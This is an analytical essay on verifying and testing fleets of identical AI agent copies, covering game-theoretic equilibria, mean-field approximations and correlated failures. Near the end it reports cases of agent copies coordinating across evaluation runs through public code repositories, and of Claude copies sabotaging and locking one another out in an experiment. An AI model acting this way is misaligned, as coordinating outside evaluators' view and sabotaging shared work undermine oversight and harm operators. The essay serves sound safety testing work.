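The first theorem requires a local optimum in mixed strategies. An agent with a mixed strategy randomly draws a complete plan at the start and follows it to the end. Neural policies normally use behavioural strategies, which assign a probability to each action and make a new draw at every decision. For agents that never forget anything, the two can produce the same results, but a small change in one may not be a small change in the other.

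The two-button example from the last section shows why this matters. Suppose that pressing both buttons in turn earns a reward of 1, that pressing the first carries a penalty of 0.1, and that a trained policy presses neither. If training raises the probability of each press to e, the agent earns e² − 0.1e, which is negative for any e between 0 and 0.1. The policy is therefore at a local optimum with respect to the small changes training makes, even though an agent that pressed both buttons would earn 0.9. The policy is not at a local optimum in mixed strategies, because following the plan "press both" with probability e earns 0.9e.

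Emmons and colleagues leave behavioural strategies to future work and acknowledge that it may be impossible to verify how close a policy is to a local optimum. Their proof also fails for some continuous actions. For example, a policy that draws its steering angle from a bell curve cannot move a little probability onto one distant angle without changing the rest.

An operator whose copies share a goal therefore still needs the deviation test from the last section, even if training has levelled off. If the test finds a profitable deviation, the operator can improve the whole fleet by having every copy follow the deviator's plan with a small probability, as the proof of the first theorem shows.

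### The absent-minded driver

Many copies forget because their memory is limited. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example of the resulting difficulties. A driver's route has two identical motorway exits, and at either one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit earns 0, leaving at the second earns 4, and driving past both earns 1.

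If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, he expects to earn

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Because the driver cannot tell the exits apart, he has only two complete plans, "always exit" and "always continue", which earn 0 and 1. A mixed strategy draws one of these plans at the start, so it earns at most 1. Forgetting therefore breaks the equivalence between the two kinds of strategy.

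A fleet with a shared policy resembles this driver because each copy has to act without knowing what the others have observed or done, just as the driver acts without knowing what he did earlier. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) suggest treating many running instances of one program as a single agent with imperfect recall. Copies with a shared random seed are then like a driver who picks an action at random once and repeats it at every exit, while copies that make their own draws are like a driver who picks again at each exit.

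The economist Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents who each handle one exit and are equally likely to come first. If one continues with probability 2/3 and the other with probability q, they earn 4/3 on average whatever q is, so a change by the second agent alone has no effect on the average, as on the common-goal channel. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) points out that the agents also have an asymmetric equilibrium in which one always exits and the other always continues. They then earn 4 if the agent who continues comes first and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. Agents with one shared policy and no identifiers cannot achieve this.

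Game theorists disagree about what the driver should consider when he thinks about changing his plan at an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, see no paradox, because the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that someone who changes his mind at one exit may well do the same at an identical one. Causal decision theorists treat the change as affecting one decision, while evidential decision theorists assume that the driver makes the same change at every exit he reaches. For a fleet, the operator can settle the question by checking whether the new policy went to one copy or all.

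### How hard the checks are

The two kinds of change also differ in how hard they are to check. In their 2024 paper, Tewolde and colleagues show that a verifier can check one-time changes in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, which lists every possible course of play. The payoff is linear in the changed probabilities, so the verifier only needs to try each action with certainty. When the change is made everywhere, the payoff becomes a polynomial of higher degree, and they know of no easy way to check it in general. On the channel, the chance of a delivery is linear in one copy's sending probability, but if all ten copies switch to the same probability p, the chance is 10p(1 − p)⁹.

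The easy check covers only one decision, so a copy that makes several still needs the last section's harder test.

Finding a stable shared policy is harder than checking one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* that the symmetric equilibria of a common-payoff game are exactly the points where gradient methods can come to rest. This strengthens Emmons and colleagues' first theorem, because such a point need not be a local optimum. In the channel example, gradient methods can come to rest at both p = 0.1 and p = 1. The result still applies to mixed strategies, so it gives no guarantee for the policy that ignores both buttons.

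They also prove that finding one of these points is CLS-complete, which means that, barring a major breakthrough, no method is fundamentally faster than gradient descent. Reaching a tolerance of ε takes time polynomial in 1/ε, so moderate precision is feasible, but each extra decimal place multiplies the running time. Their hardness proof uses five players, and Ghosh and Hollender proved the same result for two in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (2024).

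Finding the best shared policy is NP-hard, and it is also difficult in practice. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 61 decision problems with up to tens of millions of nodes in their game trees. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, finished on 27.9% of them. Regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better so far, usually converged faster than standard gradient descent and often found better strategies. In the reported cases where Gurobi finished, the faster methods found the same optimum. But Tewolde and colleagues constructed a problem in which those methods all stop arbitrarily far below the optimum.

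### Updating one copy, half the fleet or all of it

Operators often try an update on one copy first, then on part of the fleet, and finally on every copy. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. On the common-goal channel, suppose that an update raises a copy's sending probability from 0.1 to 0.2:

| Change to the ten copies | Message gets through | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 26.4% |
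| One copy updated | 38.7% | 30.3% |
| Five copies updated | 34.9% | 45.7% |
| All ten updated | 26.8% | 62.4% |
| Five copies updated, the other five silenced | 41.0% | 26.3% |

Deliveries do not fall in the trial on one copy, although the full update would reduce them by almost a third. Collisions rise in that trial, so an operator with a limit on collisions has to check them separately from the payoff.

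The last row shows that a mixture of versions can do better than either version alone. If all ten copies sent with probability 0.2, deliveries would fall to 26.8%, and if all ten were silent, there would be none. The mixture is also an equilibrium. The first theorem applies to it, with the two versions as two roles, because no small change to either version, or to both, increases deliveries. However, it fails the second theorem's test because the five active copies randomize and would do better with one designated sender.

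Other updates look bad until most of the fleet has them. Suppose that the copies in a large fleet work in random pairs. Two old copies earn 1 and two new ones earn 2, but a mixed pair earns nothing because the versions use different message formats. If a share x of the fleet has the update, the average is

(1 − x)² + 2x².

The average falls from 1 to 0.67 when a third of the copies have the update, and returns to 1 only when two thirds have it. An operator who stops the rollout when results get worse will never reach an average of 2.

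If users choose their own version, the fleet can also return to the old one. When a share x of the copies runs the new version, an old copy earns 1 − x on average and a new one earns 2x, so the old version does better when x is below one third and the new version does better when x is above it. At exactly one third, nobody gains by switching alone, but if a small group switches together, the version they switch to becomes the better choice. The operator can avoid the problem by updating every copy at once, or by first releasing a version that accepts both formats.

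Updates that different teams develop independently carry another risk. On the common-goal channel, every copy is indifferent between sending and staying silent, so even a tiny penalty for sending makes silence the best response. If each copy's owner switches it to silence while assuming that the others will keep sending, no copy sends anything. Emmons and colleagues measured this effect in their unstable random games. They changed the payoffs by a vanishingly small amount, in the most damaging way they could, and had every player switch to a best response at once. The average loss ranged from 55.9% to 89.9% of the original payoff, depending on the number of players and actions. They did not test gradual retraining, which might do less damage.

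The check an operator needs therefore depends on how many copies an update changes. If it changes one copy, the deviation test from the last section shows whether that copy can gain, but not whether the change harms safety. If it changes every copy, the operator has to evaluate the new version as a complete fleet. If it changes only some copies, the operator has to evaluate the mixture of versions at each stage of the rollout. When the copies are interchangeable, only the number of copies running each version matters, so a fleet of ten with two versions has 11 possible mixtures instead of 1,024. The operator can compare hashes to find out which mixture is running.

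## Approximating a very large fleet by its average behaviour

Counting the copies in each state stops being practical when a fleet is very large. For ten thousand copies with five local states each, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of counts. The mean-field method tracks only the fraction of copies in each state, calculates how those fractions would change in an infinite fleet, and analyses one representative copy in that setting. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of copies. But the answer is approximate, unlike the earlier section's exact results for every fleet size, so the verifier has to show that the error is small enough at the fleet's real size.

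### One copy and a distribution

The method applies when each copy is influenced by the others only through the fraction of them in each state. For example, suppose the copies share a server. At each step, a copy uses either the server or its own slower processor, and the server slows down as more copies use it. The slowdown depends only on the fraction of copies using the server, regardless of which ones they are.

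Write μₜ(s) for the fraction of copies in state s at step t. If all copies follow the policy π, the fractions at the next step are

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) × π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a, μₜ),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. In an infinite fleet with independent copies, individual luck averages out and this equation is exact. The starting fractions and the policy therefore determine the whole sequence μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, called the flow. If the copies have memory, s includes the memory state.

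A mean-field equilibrium is a policy π and a flow μ that together meet two conditions, which *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) calls optimality and consistency:

- while the fractions follow μ, no other policy earns the representative copy more than π;
- μ is the flow that results when every copy follows π.

Suppose a copy using the server gets a reward of 1 − 5m, where m is the fraction of the fleet using it, and a copy using its own processor gets 0.5. If every copy uses the server with probability 0.1, then m = 0.1 and both choices give a reward of 0.5, so this is an equilibrium. If every copy uses the server with probability 0.2, using it gives a reward of 0, and each copy would do better using its own processor.

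Mean-field control is the version for copies with a common goal. In the server example, the average reward is 0.5 + 0.5m − 5m², which is highest when 5% of the fleet uses the server. A selfish copy would then gain by always using the server, since it would earn 0.75 instead of an average of 0.51. A policy change in the control problem applies to every copy and so changes m, whereas in the game only one copy changes its policy, which leaves m the same.

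Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) prove in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that finding a mean-field equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. A verifier who already has a policy can avoid this search if the fleet runs for a fixed number of steps. The verifier calculates the flow from the equation above, then solves the representative copy's decision problem to find how much that copy could gain by deviating from the policy. This method does not work for fleets that run indefinitely and are supposed to settle into stable fractions. They also prove that finding those fractions can be just as hard, even when the policy is fixed.

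### Why the error shrinks with the square root of n

Let V(π′; μ) be the total reward of a copy that follows π′ while the fractions follow μ. Let Vₙ(π′; π) be its total reward in a real fleet of n, where the other n − 1 copies follow π. Yardim and colleagues' proof compares the two in four steps:

1. With n independent copies, the fraction in each state typically differs from μ by something on the order of 1/√n, just as the share of heads in n coin tosses differs from one half.
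2. This difference affects where the copies go next. If the environment responds gradually to the fractions, the difference after any fixed number of steps is still at most a constant divided by √n.
3. If rewards also respond gradually, Vₙ(π; π) is within C/√n of V(π; μ) for some constant C.
4. A single deviator directly changes the fractions by at most 1/n, which is smaller still. Its reward Vₙ(π′; π) is therefore also within C/√n of V(π′; μ), with a larger C if necessary.

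If the representative copy can gain at most δ by leaving π, then

Vₙ(π′; π) ≤ V(π′; μ) + C/√n ≤ V(π; μ) + δ + C/√n ≤ Vₙ(π; π) + δ + 2C/√n.

No copy in the real fleet can gain more than δ + 2C/√n by deviating alone, so the policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = δ + 2C/√n. Halving the 2C/√n term takes four times as many copies.

The proof assumes that:

- all copies face the same rules and influence one another only through the fractions;
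- the set of local states and the rules stay the same as n grows;
- transitions and rewards change gradually with the fractions, without jumps;
- the copies' starting states and random draws are independent;
- the number of steps is fixed.

The true gain can be much smaller than the bound. In the server example, a copy that uses the server slows it slightly for itself, so its best deviation is never to use the server. This gains 0.45/n, or 0.0045 with 100 copies.

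For longer tasks the bound can be too loose to use. When the environment does not amplify differences in the fractions, Yardim and colleagues' bound is proportional to H³/√n for H steps. With ten steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, a copy can earn at most 10. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the bound falls below 10 only when the fleet exceeds 10,000 copies, and it reaches 0.1 at 100 million copies.

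If the environment amplifies differences, the approximation can fail. Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which half the copies start on the left and half on the right, and a small majority on either side attracts more copies. In an infinite fleet the split stays exactly even. In a finite one, chance creates a small imbalance that grows roughly fivefold every two steps until every copy is on the same side. A million copies might start with an imbalance of 0.001, which would pass one half after about eight steps. From then on, a copy that follows the supposed equilibrium policy does worse than its best response by a fixed amount per step. Preventing this would require the fleet size to grow exponentially with the number of steps. A fleet whose copies favour whichever route is already popular could behave the same way.

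### Capacity and other thresholds

Safety limits are often thresholds. Suppose that the server can handle 15% of the fleet at once, and each copy independently uses it with probability 0.1 at each step. In the mean-field model, exactly 10% of the copies use the server at each step, so it never overloads. In a real fleet of 100 copies, more than 15 use it on about 4% of steps, and it overloads. In a fleet of 1,000, the server overloads when more than 150 copies use it, which happens on about 3 steps in ten million.

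This probability falls much faster than 1/√n because the gap between 10% and 15% stays the same while the typical fluctuation shrinks, from 3 percentage points with 100 copies to just under 1 with 1,000. If the copies are independent, the verifier can also use the standard Chernoff bound to prove, rather than approximate, that the probability of overload is at most e^(−0.0122n) for every n.

If the capacity were 10%, adding copies would not help, because a fleet of any size would overload on almost half of all steps. *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior* (Cui, Hauck and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example to show why the rules must not change abruptly. If the rules change when exactly half the copies are in one state, and the mean-field model puts exactly half there, a finite fleet keeps crossing that threshold at random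 while the model never does.

The shared radio channel violates the same assumption. Its behaviour depends on whether one agent is sending or two, but in a large fleet the corresponding fractions, 1/n and 2/n, are almost the same.

Mean-field bounds are also poorly suited to rare failures of single copies. Suppose the model gives each copy a one-in-a-million chance of crashing during a shift. In a fleet of 10,000, 1/√n is 0.01, so with an error of that order the true crash rate could be thousands of times higher than the model predicts. One crash also changes the fractions by only 0.0001, so a limit on fractions would not detect it.

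### What the copies can observe

Partial observation is less of a problem here than in small fleets because the flow is predictable. A copy that cannot observe the others can still rely on fractions that the designer calculated in advance.

Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2017) use this approximation in *Approximate Nash Equilibria in Partially Observed Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interactions*. Each copy receives only noisy observations of its own state. Given the flow, it faces a POMDP whose only hidden part is that state, whereas the deviator in an earlier section also had to track the other copies' memories. Saldi and colleagues prove that a mean-field equilibrium exists if, among other conditions, costs are bounded and the environment responds continuously. They also prove that the possible gain from deviating tends to zero as the fleet grows, but give no rate. *Indefinite Linear-Quadratic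 Partially Observed Mean-Field Game* (2025) obtains the 1/√n rate for a narrower class of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

Saldi and colleagues' theorem assumes that a deviating agent can use only its own observations, so it does not cover an attacker who takes over one copy and also watches the rest of the fleet.

Cui and colleagues study the cooperative case, where copies share a memoryless policy and act on noisy observations. During training, a central policy takes the fractions as input and chooses a rule for all the copies at each step. Because the flow is predictable, the designer can calculate the whole sequence of rules beforehand and give it to the copies, which then don't need to observe the fractions. With finitely many states and actions, the error is again of order 1/√n. The sequence is calculated for particular starting fractions, so if an outage stranded half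 the robots at one end of the warehouse, the fleet would be following rules meant for a different situation.

Copies may instead receive a measurement, while they run, of the fraction of copies in each state. *Team Optimal Control of Coupled Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing* (2020) covers the case where this measurement is noisy. It replaces the team with an imaginary coordinator, who keeps a probability distribution over the possible fractions and chooses a rule that each copy applies to its own state.

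Some results need no approximation if each copy can measure the exact fraction of copies in each state. *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) studies fleets of any finite size under four assumptions about what a copy observes: every copy's state, its own state and the exact fractions, its own state and a compressed summary of the fractions, or its own state alone. The paper proves that if a copy observes its own state and the exact fractions, and all the others follow one memoryless policy, the copy faces an MDP rather than a POMDP. Two situations that look the same to this copy can differ only in which of the others is in which state, and this doesn't affect what happens next because the others all follow the same policy. An exact equilibrium in memoryless policies therefore exists for every fleet size n.

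This result needs both conditions. If the others follow different policies, it matters which copy is in which state, and a copy may be able to infer this from its history. If the copy observes only its own state, it may be able to infer the fractions from its history too. In one of Yongacoglu and colleagues' examples, the states are numbered 1 to 10, and each copy moves either to the fleet's average, rounded up, or occasionally to 10. The average never falls. A copy that has just moved from 10 to 5 and back to 10 therefore knows that the average is above 4, which it could not know without memory. The deviation test therefore again has to include policies with memory.

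For copies that observe only their own state, Yongacoglu and colleagues obtain an approximate equilibrium in large fleets but give no convergence rate. They assume that the fleet starts with the equilibrium fraction of copies in each state, and that small departures from those fractions do not affect how copies move between states.

Having identical copies also does less harm in a large fleet. The two taxis in the first section lost half their reward because they had to toss coins. If 1,000 copies toss coins to divide themselves between two depots, the number at each depot typically differs from 500 by only about 16. *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* proves a more general result. In an infinite team whose members observe their own states and the fraction of the team in each state, a shared policy with independent random draws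 does as well as a central controller that sees everything. In a large finite team, it does nearly as well.

### Correlated copies

Everything so far depends on the copies' random draws being independent. Let Xᵢ be 1 if copy i uses the server and 0 if not, let p be the probability that it does, and let r be the correlation between any two copies. Each copy has variance p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs has covariance rp(1 − p). Adding these up and dividing by n² gives the variance of the fraction that uses the server:

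[np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)rp(1 − p)] / n² = p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With r = 0 this shrinks towards zero as n grows. With any positive r it stops shrinking at rp(1 − p). For p = 0.5, the standard deviation of the fraction is:

| Copies | Independent | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.218 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.165 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.159 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.158 |

The average of ten thousand copies with a correlation of 0.1 fluctuates about as much as the average of ten independent copies. In general, a large fleet with correlation r behaves in this respect like about 1/r independent copies. The cloned copies in the first section all drew the same random numbers, so r = 1 and their average fluctuates as much as a single copy, however large the fleet is.

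A much smaller correlation can invalidate the capacity result. Suppose that a copy uses the server whenever its customer sends a large job. One step in ten is busy, and each customer sends a large job with probability 0.19 on busy steps and 0.09 on the others. Each copy still uses the server 10% of the time, and the correlation between two copies is only 0.01. But on busy steps about 19% of a large fleet uses a server built for 15%. The overload rate for 1,000 copies rises from 3 in ten million to about 10%. With 100 copies the rate is 9.6%, so adding copies makes overload slightly more likely.

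The operator can detect this by recording what fraction of the fleet uses the server at each step. With 1,000 independent copies, that fraction would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, but here it is about 3.1.

Correlation between copies can also be negative. If at each step a dispatcher gives permission to exactly 10% of the copies, chosen at random, the share with permission does not fluctuate.

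### Adding the shared cause to the model

Common noise is randomness that affects all the copies at once, such as weather, an outage or a surge in demand. A mean-field model that includes it has a separate flow for each possible history of shared events, and the consistency condition must hold for each flow. Given the shared events, the copies are independent again, and the fractions converge as n grows.

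For the server, the fraction settles at 19% on busy steps and 9% on the others. The verifier then computes the probability that the shared events push the fraction over the limit, and correctly gets 10%. The remaining error comes from the copies' independent draws, and it shrinks as the fleet grows.

The shared cause also changes the incentives. This example uses the rewards from the start of this section and assumes that they do not depend on the size of the job. When a copy receives a large job, the probability that the step is busy rises from 10% to 19%. The copy should then expect about 10.9% of the fleet on the server, where it would earn 0.455 instead of the 0.5 it could earn on its own processor. A copy without a large job should expect 9.9% and would earn 0.505 on the server. A copy therefore does best by doing the opposite of the shared policy, and it gains 0.009 per step however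 large the fleet is. If the copies were modelled as independent, the calculated gain would be zero.

Cui and colleagues leave out common noise, but Bayraktar and Kara (2026) include it in *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations*. In their model, all copies share one hidden state, which changes partly at random and partly in response to the copies' actions. Each copy observes this state through its own noise. The hidden state remains random even with infinitely many copies, so Bayraktar and Kara calculate the distribution of the copies' actions separately for each history of that state. They prove that the best shared policy for the infinite team is nearly optimal for a team of n copies. When each action is a single number, the error is of order 1/√n, but it grows exponentially with the length of the policy's memory.

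A copy's policy may depend on everything it has observed. *Partially Observed Mean Field Games Without Perfect Recall* (2026) studies agents that remember only part of what they have observed, which is closer to deployed copies with limited memory.

A model with common noise corrects only for the shared causes the verifier puts into it. Demand and weather are easy to list, and past records show how often they vary. A flaw in the shared weights is harder to include because the inputs that trigger it may be unknown. For language-model agents, the verifier has to measure the correlation directly, as the next section describes.

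## Testing fleets of language-model agents, whose failures are correlated

The largest language models are far too big for formal proof, so evidence about a fleet of them has to come from tests. A tester starts the whole fleet, gives it work and records whether the bad event happens. Judging how much evidence a clean result provides is the hard part, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks.

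### Counting fleet runs instead of copies

Suppose a tester runs a fleet of 1,000 copies 30 times and no copy fails. If the copies failed independently, this would amount to 30,000 successful trials, and the tester could state with 95% confidence that a copy fails in at most 0.01% of runs. But if the copies share a flaw, one trigger can make them all fail at once, and that trigger has had only 30 chances to appear.

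The tester can therefore compute a valid bound from the 30 runs. If at least one copy fails in a fraction f of fleet runs, the chance of 30 clean runs is (1 − f)³⁰, which falls to 5% at f = 9.5%. After 30 clean runs, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the fleet failure rate is at most 9.5%. The same limit applies to each copy, since no copy can fail more often than the fleet does.

Correlation also makes failures harder to find. Suppose a tester runs a fleet of 1,000 copies 30 times, and each copy fails in 0.1% of runs. If the copies fail independently, 63% of fleet runs contain at least one failure, and the tester will almost certainly notice one within a few runs. If they always fail together, there is a 97% chance that all 30 runs pass, even though every copy fails at once in an average of one run per thousand.

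Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs. A single failure in 30 runs raises the limit from 9.5% to 14.9%.

These figures hold only if the runs are independent, so the tester has to draw new tasks and clear all memory, files and accounts between runs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes copies of one model that used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs. Runs connected in this way provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

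The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes a false pass more likely. However, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a rule that lets the tester stop at any time. For example, to show that more than 90% of runs are clean, the tester can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.1 after each clean run and by 0.1 after each failure, and declare a pass if the score reaches 20.

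If the true rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. The rule needs 32 clean runs in a row, compared with 29 for a test of fixed length. With one early failure, it needs 56 clean runs. The rule works however strongly the copies' failures are correlated within a run.

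### Two copies that fail together

Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly such failures are correlated. They had pairs of agents carry out 18,000 retail and financial missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. The first agent handed its work to the second, and ordinary code checked whether each agent had broken a rule. The first agent always ran mistral-small-24b. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from a different company, for 6,000 missions each.

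When two agents ran the same model, the first failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Of the 2,418 missions on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 2,177 (90.0%).

| Second agent's model | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Share of missions with a failure where both fail | Odds ratio |
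|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same company | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different company | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.5% | 107 |

The odds ratio divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. Unlike the overlap in the previous column, the odds ratio doesn't automatically change when one model is weaker. The smaller model from the same company failed alone on 757 missions, which lowered its overlap with the first agent without making their failures any more independent.

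Changing the model cut the odds ratio from 784 to 131 or 107, depending on whether the company also changed. The difference between 131 and 107 could easily be chance, so changing the company as well had no clear effect. This is limited evidence about companies, because Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one substitute of each kind in these missions, and the substitutes may also differ from the original in ability.

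Some of the shared failures could have arisen because the first agent handed over bad work, so the researchers also tested agents that worked separately on the same mission. In one design, three agents worked in parallel and the researchers changed the model of only one. The other two never saw each other's work but still had an overlap of 83% to 85%. That overlap stayed about the same whichever model the third agent ran, so a change in the tasks or the servers is unlikely to explain the main result.

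Difficult missions probably account for part of the correlation, since even models from different companies failed together more than twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Copies that work on different tasks may therefore share fewer failures than these pairs did.

The result matters most when an operator runs two copies in the hope that at least one will be right. Suppose each copy fails on 10% of tasks and the overlap is again 90%. If both fail on a fraction x of tasks, at least one fails on 0.2 − x, so x = 0.9(0.2 − x). Both copies therefore fail on about 9.5% of tasks, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. The second copy succeeds on only about one in twenty of the tasks the first copy fails, whereas an independent copy would succeed on nine in ten.

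The 90% overlap may not hold at lower failure rates. If the odds ratio, rather than the overlap, stays constant at 784, both copies fail on about 9.0% of tasks, which hardly changes the conclusion. In a smaller test with a stronger first agent, the two agents failed on 1.7% and 5.9% of missions and the overlap fell to 29%, but the odds ratio remained very high.

Correlation helps when every copy has to succeed. With a 90% overlap, at least one of the two copies fails on 10.5% of tasks, compared with 19% if they were independent. An operator who assumes independence will therefore underestimate the reliability of a chain of agents and overestimate the reliability gained from a backup.

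### A bound that does not assume independence

Sometimes an operator has data on small groups of copies but not on the whole fleet. Suppose three copies each succeed on 90% of tasks, and every pair succeeds together on 88%. Copy 1 then succeeds where copy 2 fails on 2% of tasks, and where copy 3 fails on 2%. So all three succeed together on at least 90 − 2 − 2 = 86% of tasks, however their failures are related. Without the figures for pairs, the guaranteed minimum would be only 70%, because the three copies might fail on different tasks.

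Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this reasoning into a linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value of a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the 2ᵐ possible patterns of success and failure among m agents. These probabilities must add up to 1 and match the measured success rates of single agents and groups. The solver finds the lowest probability that all the agents succeed.

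The measured rates contain sampling error, so the program allows each one to vary within a confidence range. The ranges are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, every one of them contains its true rate. If they all do, the true pattern of dependence is among those the solver searches, so the lowest value it finds cannot be above the true success rate.

The researchers applied this to four agents running the same model on 717 missions. All four agents succeeded on 53.28% of the missions. The certified minimum was 24.55% using the ten success rates for single agents and pairs, and rose to 41.16% when the rates for the four groups of three were added. Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling error, since the minimum would be 52.72% if the 14 rates were exact.

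An operator who has run all four agents together can count the missions on which all of them succeeded. For 382 successes in 717 missions, the standard calculation gives a minimum success rate of about 0.50, so whole-fleet runs are the better evidence when available.

The linear program soon becomes too large as agents are added, with about 10¹⁵ unknowns for 50 agents. If the copies are interchangeable, only the number of failures matters, so a fleet of 1,000 has just 1,001 unknowns. But we can infer little about a fleet of that size from data on pairs. Suppose each copy fails on 1% of tasks and any two fail together on 0.95%. Then each of the other 999 copies fails while copy 1 succeeds on 0.05% of tasks. If those tasks are different for every copy, at least one copy in the fleet fails on about 51% of all tasks.

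A verifier could get a tighter figure by assuming a particular form of correlation, but the assumption may be wrong in a way the verifier can't detect from the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues demonstrated this with two artificial systems of three agents. In both, each agent succeeded 60% of the time and each pair succeeded together 46.5% of the time. All three succeeded together 39.2% of the time in the first system, as a common statistical model predicts, but 33.0% in the second.

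When they fitted that model to data from the second system, its supposed 95% lower limit was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in only 1% of trials with 2,000, because the additional data made the estimate more precise around the wrong number. The linear program's limit was correct in every trial.

### Discussion makes copies more alike

Copies that share blind spots can become more alike when they read one another's work. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this in code generation, hiring and the review of scientific papers. They gave copies of one model different roles, such as checking code for security or readability, and had them score the work over five rounds, repeating each test ten times. In most setups, the variance of the agents' scores fell by about half or more.

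In code generation, the reviews reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to 50%. But among programs the reviewers rated ready for use, some kinds of flaw became more common from one round to the next. An operator who looked only at the overall rate would miss this. Several of the flaws also appeared with different models, so an attacker could exploit them in many codebases.

The hiring test shows that one bad copy can affect the others. Ganesh and colleagues instructed one evaluator to favour stereotypical hiring outcomes for two rounds. The other evaluators picked up the bias and kept it after the researchers removed the instruction. An operator who removes a compromised copy from a fleet should therefore also check or reset the copies that communicated with it.

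Agents might also converge without discussion, just from rereading their own work. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of discussion and rereading by running the same agents in groups and alone. Each run had 25 agents with different roles, all using the same 7- or 8-billion-parameter model. They considered one of four political questions for ten rounds, starting with roughly equal numbers on each side. In the solo runs, each agent saw only its own earlier replies.

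Variance in opinion fell by an average of 44% among agents working alone, and by between 70% and 86% in groups, depending on who could read whose replies. The group ended with less variance than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still held an opinion was on the same side. In 21 of those, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme, so the groups were not simply compromising.

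Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways of preserving disagreement through prompts. The most effective showed each agent the arguments in two different orders and let it change its opinion only if both orders moved it the same way. This kept more variance than ordinary discussion in 84 of 108 runs. None of the methods prevented the loss of variance. They mostly delayed by about one round the point at which half of it was gone.

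The models were small and the questions had no correct answers, so the study measured the spread of opinions rather than shared mistakes. Still, about two thirds of the loss in spread had occurred by the second round. An operator who uses several copies to check a piece of work should therefore collect each copy's verdict before that copy sees the others'.

Ganesh and colleagues found that mixing different models did not solve the problem. Mixed groups still amplified particular security flaws, spread the hiring bias and widened the differences between research fields. Rerunning the same model with new random seeds did not help either. Fadel and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

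Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that mixing models can help if they differ in a relevant way. They compared 38 models that did not interact. They estimated how differently two models produce text by compressing pairs of their responses together, since responses that share patterns compress to a smaller size. Groups of five models chosen to differ in this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability. Differences in the meaning of the models' responses did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers accounted for differences in how the models produce text.

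Mixing models therefore reduces correlated failure without removing it, at the cost of dividing the fleet into types.

### Failures that a test of one copy cannot find

In an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, three copies of one Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model they tested.

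The copies quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A test of one copy would not reveal this behaviour because the conflict requires at least two. Some Mythos copies also locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so a tester who checked only how the episode ended would miss that harm.

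Even copies with a common goal can do worse together than one copy that has all the facts. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options and gave each agent only some of the relevant facts. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, so they had to share what each one knew to choose correctly. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85% of episodes, but groups of the other models were right in only 17% to 36%.

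In other tests, each copy behaved sensibly but together they overloaded a shared resource, as in the crowded radio channel. Agents managing jobs for a system with limited capacity kept asking it to accept their work, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. The copies also made the same arbitrary choices. When 30 agents started a software project at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

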